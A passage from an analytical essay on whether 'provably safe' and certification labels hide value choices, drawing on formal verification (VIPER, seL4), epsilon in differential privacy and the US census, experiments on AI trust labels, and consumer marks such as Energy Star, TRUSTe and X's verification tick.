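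The arguments over VIPER's advertisements were about whether a proof existed and what it covered, not about values. People might have contested at least one choice in VIPER's specification, which is that the chip stops when something goes wrong. Stopping suits a railway signal that turns red, but it suits an aircraft only if another computer can take over. Brock and Hunt instead praised the design as "safety-conscious". The case shows that the qualifications on a proof can disappear before the claim reaches customers, even when the researchers have written them down. It can't show that proofs lend unearned legitimacy to value choices, because nobody in the dispute was arguing about those choices.

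### How the seL4 developers state their assumptions

The developers of seL4, the formally verified operating-system kernel, have handled this better. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, announced the proof and listed its assumptions. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for one family of processors by checking the machine instructions themselves.

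The project's website explains the remaining assumptions in plain language. For example, some devices, such as network cards, can write to a computer's memory without going through the processor. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so the proof holds only if the system switches this ability off or the device is trustworthy. The developers claim that the kernel follows its specification as long as the assumptions hold, and they leave it to users to judge whether the specification is what they need.

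seL4 has the same kinds of gap as VIPER, with an imperfect model of the hardware at one end and people's intentions at the other. The difference is that a customer can learn about them from the people who make the claim. Charter, by its own account, had to wait a year for an academic's report. Publishing the assumptions does not stop others from shortening the claim, however. A New Scientist headline in 2015 called the kernel "unhackable".

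### A proof that holds for any epsilon

A finished proof would have settled most of the argument about VIPER. The proof for *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people they describe, is sound, but people disagree about a number in it, called epsilon (ε).

Statistics offices need such methods because exact totals can reveal information about individuals. Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who helped invent differential privacy, gives an example in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a post that other leaders in the field co-signed. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish how many employees any one firm has, so the bureau publishes only totals for groups of firms.

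Suppose these totals show that the two breweries together employ 65 people and that South Bend's two firms together employ 55. Another total shows that the county's two publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, employ 70. Adding 65 and 70 counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting 55 removes the South Bend firms and leaves 80, which is twice the number of people at North Bend's brewery. Anyone can therefore work out that the brewery has 40 employees, even though nobody published that figure.

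Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the statistics. Let M be the procedure that turns data into published figures, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in only one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible publications,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Whatever the office publishes, it would have been nearly as likely to publish the same thing if you had answered differently. Epsilon sets how close the two probabilities must be. If epsilon is 0, the statistics are useless because nobody's answers affect them.

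For a simple count, the proof takes only a few lines. If the true count is c, the office can draw its noise so that the probability density of publishing the number x is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x − c|).

Changing one person's record changes c by at most 1, so it changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The argument holds for every positive ε, just as the proof about following distances holds whenever the rear car's braking figure is smaller than the front car's.

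The choice of ε determines how much a snooper can learn. Suppose he wants to know whether his neighbour reported a lodger, and already knows everybody else's answers. The definition implies that the published figures can multiply his odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | Most that his odds can grow | If he starts 50% sure | If he starts 1% sure | Chance that the published count, once rounded, is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
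| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% | 39% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The neighbour can still plausibly deny having a lodger when ε is 1, but when ε is 10, the guarantee allows the snooper to go from a vague suspicion to near certainty, and the count is almost always exactly right. An office could truthfully call either publication "differentially private".

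Epsilons also add up. Ten publications at ε = 1 about the same people permit as much privacy loss as one at ε = 10, so a small figure for each publication can hide a large total. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that each item the software sent to Apple had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. Apple had advertised its use of differential privacy without publishing these figures, so the researchers had to extract them from the code.

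### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau, by contrast, published its epsilon when it applied differential privacy to the 2020 census, whose detailed figures the states need to draw electoral districts. In April 2021 it released test data with a total epsilon of 12.2. Many users complained that the figures were too inaccurate, and in June a committee of Bureau officials settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

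An epsilon of 17.14 allows the snooper's odds to grow by a factor of 28 million. Under the guarantee, someone who gave a one-in-a-million chance to a fact about his neighbour could end up 97 per cent sure of it. The Bureau used a slightly looser definition, which adds a tiny allowance to the limit. The limit covers the worst case, a snooper who knows everyone else's answers and extracts everything he can from every table at once. The Bureau divided the total among many tables, so the noise in the count for a single block was far greater than a total of 17.14 suggests. Real snoopers would probably learn much less than the limit allows, but nobody can prove how much less without assumptions about what they know. Avoiding such assumptions was a large part of the method's appeal.

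Choosing epsilon means trading accuracy against privacy, and some people have a stake in both. Tribal governments and small towns rely on accurate counts for funding and planning, and civil-rights groups warned that noise could make it harder to draw districts in which minority voters can elect their candidates. Members of small communities are also the easiest to identify in detailed tables. No theorem determines how much accuracy they should give up for privacy, or the reverse. The Bureau also decided that some figures, such as each state's total population, should have no noise at all. Alabama sued to stop the use of differential privacy, and a federal court denied its request in 2021.

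In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy analysed the controversy as a struggle over uncertainty, trust and the legitimacy of the census. Many users had treated census figures as plain facts, though the figures had always contained errors. Since 1990 the Bureau had also deliberately altered some figures by *swapping* the records of similar households in different places, but it kept the swapping rate secret, so users had no published rate to dispute. The noise the Bureau deliberately added in 2020 made the uncertainty obvious, and users lost trust in both the data and the Bureau. boyd and Sarathy argue that better communication and technical repairs will not be enough to restore that trust.

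This is close to the opposite of what the argument about labels predicts. The guarantee had a sound proof, yet people questioned its central value choice and its perceived legitimacy fell. It may have fallen too far, since the older figures had also been inexact, in ways people could not check. The people who asked were mostly demographers, state officials and advocacy groups, who work with census tables and could measure the noise in the test data. Like the opponents of the Army Corps of Engineers, they had a stake in the outcome and the staff to challenge it. Nothing similar happened with Apple's users, who had no epsilon to argue about and saw no loss when the noise was large.

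### The proposed register of epsilons

For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had used the method. They found no consensus on how to choose epsilon, or even on how to approach the question. They warned that a careless implementation provides privacy mostly in name. They proposed an Epsilon Registry, a public record of the values organisations had chosen and how they had implemented the method, so that organisations could learn from one another and outsiders could compare them.

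Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, has done part of this informally by keeping a public list on his blog of real-world uses and the epsilons that organisations have disclosed. The list relies on voluntary disclosure, and organisations with something embarrassing to report have the least reason to disclose it.

Under current policy, the US census, the most prominent public example, will stop using differential privacy. On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from all publications of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, with the stated aim of giving the public accurate and objective information. The ban covers swapping as well as differential privacy, which the Census Bureau had planned to use again in 2030. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes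 "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping, the preferred method and permits withholding figures only as a last resort.

Dwork and the co-signatories argue that the motive was political. They quote an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, complains that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship from the census. They add that the order bypassed legally required procedures, and that Congress has already made it a crime to publish data that identifies a respondent.

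A defender of the order could reply that a minister who answers to an elected president has a better claim than a committee of officials to weigh accuracy against privacy. That is a reasonable argument about who should choose, though it is weaker if the order broke the law on procedure, and it doesn't show that the choice was good. The brewery totals were exact, and although they were coarse, they revealed every firm's number of employees.

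The ban also leaves the value choice in place. Officials will still decide how coarse a table must be before they publish it, and so how much risk a respondent bears, but critics will no longer have epsilon, the number people had been arguing about, to measure that risk. Census Bureau officials have conceded that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, expects the lost data to include some of the race and ethnicity figures that health researchers use.

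## How people respond to certified and verified AI

Demographers could measure the noise in the census tables themselves, but someone deciding whether to use an AI product usually has only the seller's description and perhaps a label. To find out what the label adds, researchers have shown people the same fictional AI system with and without one. Nearly all of these experiments measure trust, so they mainly test premise 2, that people take a label as evidence that a system is safe or fair. They give less direct evidence for or against premise 3, that people then ask fewer questions about how the standard was chosen.

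### A robo-adviser with a proof

One experiment used a claim very similar to "provably safe". Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Any money they kept would lose value to inflation.

Each participant met one of four advisers, chosen at random. Three were versions of FinBot, a program that invests clients' money automatically, and the fourth was a human, Holger Müller. One group was given no information about how FinBot was checked. Another read that the TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had tested and certified it. The third read that FinBot had a mathematical proof of its correct functioning, and therefore "formal guarantees".

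| | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 | €59,700 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The proof did not raise stated trust. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that any increase was probably no more than a tenth of a point. The certificate made no difference to trust either. The TÜV group read that an outside body had tested FinBot, the other group read that it had been mathematically verified, and the two trusted it almost equally. This bears on the suspicion that the word "proved" misleads people more than "tested" does.

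The investment results are harder to interpret. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than without it, and Tausch and colleagues take this as a strong hint that verification affects what people do, perhaps without their noticing. Their statistical tests give this idea little support. If labels had no effect, differences in average investment at least as large as those observed would turn up about half the time. Participants also favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can shift the median a lot.

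People invested about €4,300 more on average with the verified FinBot than with the one without information. With about 130 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly range from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. Detecting a gap of €4,300 reliably would take about 800 people per group. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a rise in stated trust, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect on behaviour.

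The result might also depend on the caveat in each description. The description of the verified FinBot added that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in its work, and the certified group read that certification did not ensure correct functioning. Few advertisers would volunteer such caveats. If the caveats kept trust from rising, that would be encouraging, because they are easy to add. But no group read either claim without its caveat, so the experiment did not test whether the caveats had this effect.

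### Feeling that one understands

The proof's one clear effect was that people who encountered the verified FinBot felt surer that they knew how it worked, what it was for and what its limits were. Tausch and colleagues welcome this, and suggest that verification helps people form a picture of a system sooner. However, they measured how sure people felt, but not whether they were right.

It is doubtful how much the participants could have understood. They read that FinBot "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver", but not who had decided what those results were. The paper gives an example of a property that one could prove, part of which is that for every client x,

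RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x)),

where f(x) is the portfolio that the program recommends to that client. Somebody has to decide which answers in the interview make a client risk-averse, and which portfolios count as low-risk. A bank that earns more from riskier funds would benefit from a generous definition of "low-risk", and the proof would go through just as well.

After the interview, all participants saw the same mixture of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. A cautious client might have wondered who had judged this portfolio suitable for them. The questionnaire covered trust, control and the portfolio's risk, but participants could not use it to raise that question.

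People who feel they understand a system have less reason to ask about it, so a label could reduce questions by increasing that feeling. But the certified FinBot and the human adviser also scored higher than the FinBot without information, so people may simply feel better informed after reading an extra paragraph.

An earlier study suggests that people don't understand verification very well. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports online tests of several kinds of seal for AI systems, and what people said they wanted from such seals. Participants understood the verification seals least, although verification was the assurance they wanted most. The seals generally made no difference to trust.

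### Labels that raise trust

Other researchers have found clear increases in trust. An early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), found that certification labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, then ran three experiments. The first two used a fictional system called MyJob, which decides whether job applicants get an interview. Participants in one group saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with a short explanation, and participants in the other saw no label. All of them then rated MyJob on scales from 1 to 7.

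In the first experiment, with 128 participants, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points, belief in its goodwill and integrity by 0.84, and intention to use it by 1.10. The second, with 232 participants, also tested a fuller label that listed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The simple label raised belief in competence by 2.06 points and the fuller one by 2.63.

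These are very large effects, and the researchers had recruited the participants, whose average age was about 28, through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people who matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. The fuller label now raised belief in competence from 4.27 to 5.06, less than a third of the earlier increase. That is still substantial, and it is probably the best estimate of the three. It may even be too high for ordinary conditions, because people in the unlabelled group read that the system had not received a certification label, and distrust caused by that statement could account for part of the gap.

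The third experiment also tested how a label affects competitors. Each participant rated two systems in turn. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one as less competent (3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no label on either system) and were less inclined to use it. If this holds in real markets, a company could lose customers by not seeking a label, however good its product. Whoever writes the standard would then gain influence over companies that never agreed to it.

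None of this shows that the extra trust was unearned. The explanation in the third experiment described a foundation that awarded the label, a panel of experts that checked the system, and criteria that came from a European Commission expert group. It is reasonable to believe a system is more competent after reading this. And because MyJob did not exist, there was no fact about how much trust it deserved.

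The fuller label told people which principles the experts had considered but not how they had interpreted them, yet it increased trust by about half a point more than the simple label. Fairness is one of the seven principles, and as the dispute over COMPAS showed, a system can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may treat a label as a sign that somebody has already dealt with the risks. That would be an example of premise 2, but it is their interpretation of the results, not something they measured.

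### Colours and equations without content

A label can affect people even when nobody has defined its levels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label (a red, yellow or green circle). They read short descriptions of the European Commission's seven criteria and were told that the colour showed how well the product met them overall.

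Pfeuffer deliberately did not explain what a product had to do to earn a green light or how the seven criteria combined into one colour. There were no such rules. Pfeuffer paired colours with products at random, on the view that objective criteria for such levels do not yet exist. Trust, acceptance and the intention to use a product all rose from red to yellow to green, and people attached a higher price to products with better colours. The trust ratings were more than 10²³¹ times as likely if the colours mattered as if they did not, which is overwhelming evidence of an effect but does not measure its size.

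Combining seven criteria into one colour requires a value choice, such as whether strong privacy protection can make up for unequal treatment of different users. The participants relied on that choice without seeing it. Those who reported knowing more about AI responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less than other participants did.

There is an innocent explanation. Besides the label, participants had only a picture, a logo and sometimes a slogan to go on, and the instructions told them what the colours meant. Each participant also saw all three colours, which invites comparison. Most people would sensibly take a green light at face value in those conditions. The experiment shows that undefined levels can change people's judgements when information is scarce, as it often is in a shop. It does not show that the effect would last once someone pointed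 out that the levels were undefined.

Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer regards this as a bias towards the middle, because the participants had no information to justify it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, by contrast, people gave unlabelled systems lower ratings after seeing a labelled one. This may be because those participants read that the system had no certificate, while Pfeuffer's saw only an empty space.

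The closest parallel for proofs comes from outside AI. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research in anthropology and sociology from the summaries of two papers. For each person, one summary included an extra sentence that gave the equation of a mathematical model. Eriksson had taken the sentence from an unrelated paper, so it made no sense in the summary. On average, people rated the research more highly when the summary included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

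This fits the idea that mathematics impresses people who cannot evaluate it. But Eriksson's participants were judging scholarship, where an equation might reasonably suggest careful work, not deciding whether to accept a risk. The people shown the verified FinBot saw a statement that a formal proof existed but no formula, and they trusted the bot no more than the others did. Mathematics may need to be visible to impress people, or it may impress them less when it comes from someone selling a product.

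### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who vouches for a label. The seals in *In seal we trust?* generally made no difference, but participants trusted a system more if they trusted the institution that had issued its seal. De Almeida and colleagues described a specialised foundation and an expert panel, while the text about FinBot's proof named nobody who had checked it. A computer scientist may not care who checked it, since anyone can run a proof checker, but a bank customer might see the proof as just the bank praising its own product. The issuer cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because a certificate from the well-known TÜV did no better.

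Tausch and colleagues also discuss the possibility that seals raise trust only up to a threshold, so that they add nothing for people who already trust a website or system fairly well. This seems plausible, but it does not easily explain the difference between FinBot and MyJob. Without a label, average trust in FinBot was a little over halfway up its scale, and so was the corresponding rating in the third experiment of *Beyond Black Boxes*. The questions were different, so the comparison is crude.

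The evidence on stakes is also inconsistent. Scharowski et al. found larger effects when more was at stake. De Almeida and colleagues found that the label worked about equally well for job and university applications as for recommendations of music and television series. All of these stakes were hypothetical, and people may read the small print more carefully when they could lose a real job offer or inheritance.

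The wording of the labels could matter more than any of these, because the explanation of the MyJob label had no caveat like FinBot's. A researcher could check this by repeating either experiment with the caveat shown to only one group.

### What happens after people use the system

Labels also seem to matter less once people know how an adviser has performed. After the participants had invested, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that their adviser had made 10 per cent a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Those told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those told of a loss rated it at 3.42, even though the text had explained that market conditions were partly responsible. This gap is far larger than any difference between the labels.

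*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), by Wischnewski and three colleagues, examined how certificates affect people before and after they use an AI system. According to RC Trust (2026), the research centre that announced the paper, certificates raised people's expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee. The figures here are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by a firm that sells AI consulting. According to that summary, 644 people worked with an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. Before they used it, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

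According to the same account, the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance after people had used the system, and the system's reliability mattered most. When the system performed badly, a certificate made the disappointment worse, which lowered trust. One benefit was that people with an unreliable but certified system followed its correct advice more often.

This suggests that ordinary use can correct some misplaced trust, at least when people can see the errors. It would not correct a mistaken belief about a value choice. A user may notice that the AI has missed an infestation, but a passenger whose taxi follows the car ahead at 42 metres instead of 83 will probably notice only that the journey is quick.

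A label could change people's behaviour more or less than their answers in these studies suggest. In the FinBot experiment, people who trusted their adviser more invested more, with a correlation of 0.46, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much they invested. De Almeida and colleagues measured intentions, and Pfeuffer's participants named prices they never had to pay.

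### An experiment on the questions people ask

The drop in vigilance is the finding closest to premise 3, but vigilance towards a system is different from scrutiny of its standard. A vigilant user checks whether the AI has identified the infestation correctly, but may never ask who decided how many missed infestations were acceptable to reduce false alarms. A label could make people more likely to ask this, if worrying less about errors leaves them more attention for it. None of the experiments above measured whether a label changes how often people ask.

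A direct test could use the town that is deciding whether to license automated taxis. Several groups of residents would read the same page about the taxis, including the fact that they keep at least 42 metres behind the car in front at 108 km/h. The page would not mention who set that distance. The groups would differ in one line:

- no claim about safety,
- "tested over a million miles",
- "provably keeps its distance",
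- "provably safe",
- "provably safe, at a distance that the company chose".

Participants would then write down any questions they wanted the council to ask the company. Coders who did not know which line each person had read would separate questions about whether the taxis work as described from questions about who chose the distance and why. Premise 3 predicts fewer questions of the second kind under "provably safe" than under no claim. If the argument applies to proofs in particular, there should also be fewer than under "tested". Defenders of formal specifications could predict the opposite, since once the taxi is proven to keep 42 metres, the obvious thing left to dispute is the choice of 42 metres. Their prediction is most likely to hold for the narrower claim, "provably keeps its distance".

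People may ask no questions because they have no objection, so counting questions would not be enough. Everyone would next learn that the company had chosen 42 metres over 83, and how that choice affects traffic and the risk to people in the car ahead. They could then object. If many people who had read "provably safe" and asked nothing now objected, their earlier silence was a poor sign of acceptance. If hardly anyone objected, the label would have done the town little harm. The researchers could also let people give up part of their payment to see the specification, which would measure behaviour as well as opinion.

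The experiment would need more participants than most of those so far. Suppose that 20 per cent of people ask who chose the distance when there is no label. To detect a fall to 10 per cent reliably, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, and about 900 to detect a fall to 15 per cent. If only 2 per cent ask without a label, the label could hardly lower that figure, and the result would support the objection that passengers never ask such questions.

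Journalists and licensing officials would be more informative participants because asking questions is part of their job, but few researchers could recruit hundreds of them. A study could use fewer people by having each official review several applications with different labels. However, officials who saw "tested" on one application and "provably safe" on the next might guess the study's purpose and ask about the standard for that reason.

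## Consumer certification marks and the trust they create

A certification mark on a product shows that its maker or a third party has assessed the product against a standard. Like "provably safe", the mark stands in for a long document that few buyers will read. Shoppers have been paying for real products with certification marks for about a century, so there is better evidence of what these marks do over time than there is for AI labels. Participants in the experiments on AI labels read about invented products for a few minutes and mostly risked no money.

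### Energy Star beside the detailed label

American refrigerators can carry two energy labels. By law, every model must display the yellow EnergyGuide, which gives its yearly electricity use and the cost of that electricity at the national average price. The US Environmental Protection Agency introduced the other label, Energy Star, in 1992. Makers may put this logo, which has no figures, on models that beat the federal minimum standard by a set margin. For full-size refrigerators the margin was 15 per cent until April 2008 and 20 per cent afterwards.

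*How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) used a large retailer's sales records to find out which label buyers rely on. The data covered about 45,000 purchases in each of three income groups between 2008 and 2011. When the efficiency margin required for the star rose in April 2008, 674 of the 1,483 models that the retailer sold that year lost the star, so the same shop sold the same refrigerator first with the star and then without it. Electricity prices also ranged from 3 to 42 cents per kilowatt-hour across the country, so a refrigerator using 520 kilowatt-hours a year would cost $16 a year to run in the cheapest place and $218 in the most expensive.

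These differences reveal how people choose. Buyers who look at running costs respond to the price of electricity and do not mind if a model loses its star. Buyers who rely on the star treat all certified models as equally efficient, and the rest respond to neither. Leaving out rebates and personal taste, the model gives a refrigerator one of these values, depending on the buyer:

- q − ηP − θC for a buyer who looks at running costs,
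- q − ηP + (τ + θs)D for a buyer who relies on the star,
- q − ηP for a buyer who ignores energy.

Here q is quality, P is the price, C is the yearly running cost, and D is 1 for a certified model and 0 otherwise. The average yearly saving from a certified model is s. The weights η and θ measure how much buyers care about price and running cost, and τ is the value they place on the star beyond the saving. Dividing τ by η converts it into dollars.

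| Household income | Look at running costs | Rely on the star | Use neither | Worth of the star beyond the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column is surprisingly high. In 2008 certified models used an average of 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than uncertified ones, which saves about $140 over an 18-year life at the national electricity price. Buyers who relied on the star would pay for that saving plus at least $163 more. They may have enjoyed helping the environment, or wrongly assumed that certified refrigerators were better in other ways. Houde considers both explanations and cannot separate them.

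The star may crowd out the more accurate label. To estimate this effect, Houde simulated the same market without the star, keeping the models and prices fixed. Without the star, more buyers studied running costs, and the average buyer was $5 to $12 better off. That is a small gain on a $1,300 purchase, and it shrinks to less than $3 if the star's extra worth is set to zero. The simulation leaves out any pollution that the star prevents by encouraging makers to build more efficient models.

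No one observed buyers turning away from the cost figures on the yellow label. In the model, removing the star always increases the share of people who study running costs, so the result that the star crowds out attention to those costs follows partly from the assumptions. The sales records are good evidence that some people use the star in place of cost figures, but weaker evidence that those people would otherwise have read the figures, since many might have ignored energy altogether.

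This mostly supports premise 1 of the argument about "provably safe" labels, that people do not read the specification. The refrigerators carried a dollar figure for running costs, and in every income group at least four buyers in ten did not use it. Presumably even fewer people would use a document in formal logic. But a buyer who studies running costs is not asking who chose the 20 per cent margin, so the sales records provide little evidence about premise 3.

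### Fifteen approvals for products that did not exist

Until 2011 the EPA and the Department of Energy, which jointly ran Energy Star, mostly took makers' word for their products' efficiency. Authorities still rely on makers' own declarations for many products under Europe's CE marking. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the Energy Star process by inventing four companies and 20 products. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), 15 of the products were approved, two were not, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Real firms contacted two of the fake companies, wanting to buy from them, after seeing them listed as Energy Star partners.

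GAO tested only applications. Officials said that they also checked products already on sale and that companies reported competitors who cheated, but GAO examined neither safeguard. Its result therefore doesn't show how many real refrigerators carried the star without qualifying for it. Some certainly did, because in January 2010 the EPA withdrew the star from 21 models after finding that an incorrect test had understated their electricity use.

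The agencies then made the process much stricter. Since January 2011 an independent body has had to certify each product, using test results from a recognised laboratory, before it can carry the star. Energy Star now lists more than 20 such bodies and over 500 laboratories. The programme's rules also called for retesting at least a tenth of certified models.

All of this improved conformance, but the choice of margin was a separate matter, and the complaints about it came from manufacturers. For GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), auditors interviewed 23 manufacturers, along with retailers, utilities and others. Many said they needed the star to sell in many markets, even though the programme was voluntary. They also complained that the EPA did not explain how it set the required performance levels, and that no independent body could review its decisions. The interviews were too few to represent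 all the companies involved, but the Army Corps of Engineers' figures also drew questions mainly from organisations with money at stake.

The Department of Energy set the performance levels for Energy Star refrigerators until a 2009 agreement, after which the EPA set them. Shoppers had little reason to notice which agency made the choice. Freedman (2026) reports in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* that the two agencies settled another transition plan for the programme in September 2026.

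### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

From the late 1990s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe to assess their privacy practices, and display its seal if they passed. Economists would expect such an offer to lead to *adverse selection* if the checks are weak. Dubious sites would be keener to apply because they gain a great deal from a seal, while well-known, honest ones gain little.

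Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, states the condition that a seal must meet to be worth anything. Seeing it should make a visitor more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site).

To test this, Edelman relied on SiteAdvisor, a firm he advised, to judge which sites deserved trust. Its software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

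According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites showed that 5.4 per cent of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. Someone who knew these figures would have been slightly less confident in a site with the seal than in one without it, though most people who relied on the seal would have come to no harm.

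Edelman blames low standards and lax enforcement. At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, and some of its later rules repeated existing law. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. None of the 3,416 user complaints after January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site. TRUSTe also depended on fees from the sites it judged, so being stricter would have cost it money.

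TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Both accounts could be accurate, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. A test address given to one certified site received 485 messages in a week. Visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, which the rules did not require.

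A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had limited positive value. So the problem came from how TRUSTe certified sites and does not affect every privacy seal.

The seals may also have influenced officials. Companies had founded TRUSTe partly because they preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy. This somewhat supports premise 3, which matters most for officials, although the FTC might have favoured self-regulation anyway.

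Fifteen years later, the FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual reviews it promised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after public comment, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies. The FTC did not claim that the standard TRUSTe had promised to apply was too low, though Edelman's figures had suggested that it was.

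### Qualities that nobody certified

Some marks lead people to believe things the standard doesn't cover. American organic rules govern how farmers and manufacturers produce food, and set no limit on calories. But Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz (2010) found that students judged Oreo biscuits "made with organic flour and sugar" lower in calories than ordinary Oreos, even when the nutrition panel gave the same calorie count for both. Besson and colleagues (2019) also found that people underestimated the calories in organic food.

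The evidence on taste is weaker. In a well-known experiment, shoppers rated identical foods differently when one carried an organic label. The experiment came from the laboratory of Brian Wansink, and his employer, Cornell University, found in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the result.

In the calorie result, people drew a mistaken inference from a true label even with the correct figure in front of them. Something similar seems likely to happen with AI. Parents who hear that a taxi "provably keeps its distance" might also assume that it is careful around cyclists, or with recordings from its cameras. No one appears to have tested this, and people may judge more carelessly on a questionnaire, as in the organic studies, than when the judgement concerns their children.

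### X's blue mark

Twitter used to give a blue tick to prominent accounts after confirming who was behind them. In November 2017 it paused the scheme, saying that people had come to see the identity check as an endorsement. As with the organic label on biscuits, the check was real, but people assumed it covered more than it did.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, it began selling its verification tick to subscribers, and the following year he renamed the company X. The European Commission objected that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying who they were, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports. The fine, issued on 5 December 2025, was the first under that law and also covered X's advertising records and researchers' access to its data. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA*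 (2025), from the Polish regulator, adds that the law does not require platforms to verify users, but X broke it by implying that it had.

Little has been settled since. X proposed changes to the tick in March 2026, and the Commission said it would assess them (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for the other two breaches, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

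Engineers also call a system "verified" when it has a proof of conformance. A company with such a proof would have a good answer to the complaint against X, because it would have checked something. X's case therefore doesn't show how regulators would treat a label that is true but misleading.

### How Underwriters Laboratories and kosher certifiers earned trust

The UL mark on electrical goods comes from Underwriters Laboratories, which the engineer William Henry Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894 with backing from insurers. The insurers paid for the damage when faulty wiring started a fire, so they had a strong reason to want strict tests. Manufacturers later paid for certification, as websites paid TRUSTe, but other pressures kept the mark useful.

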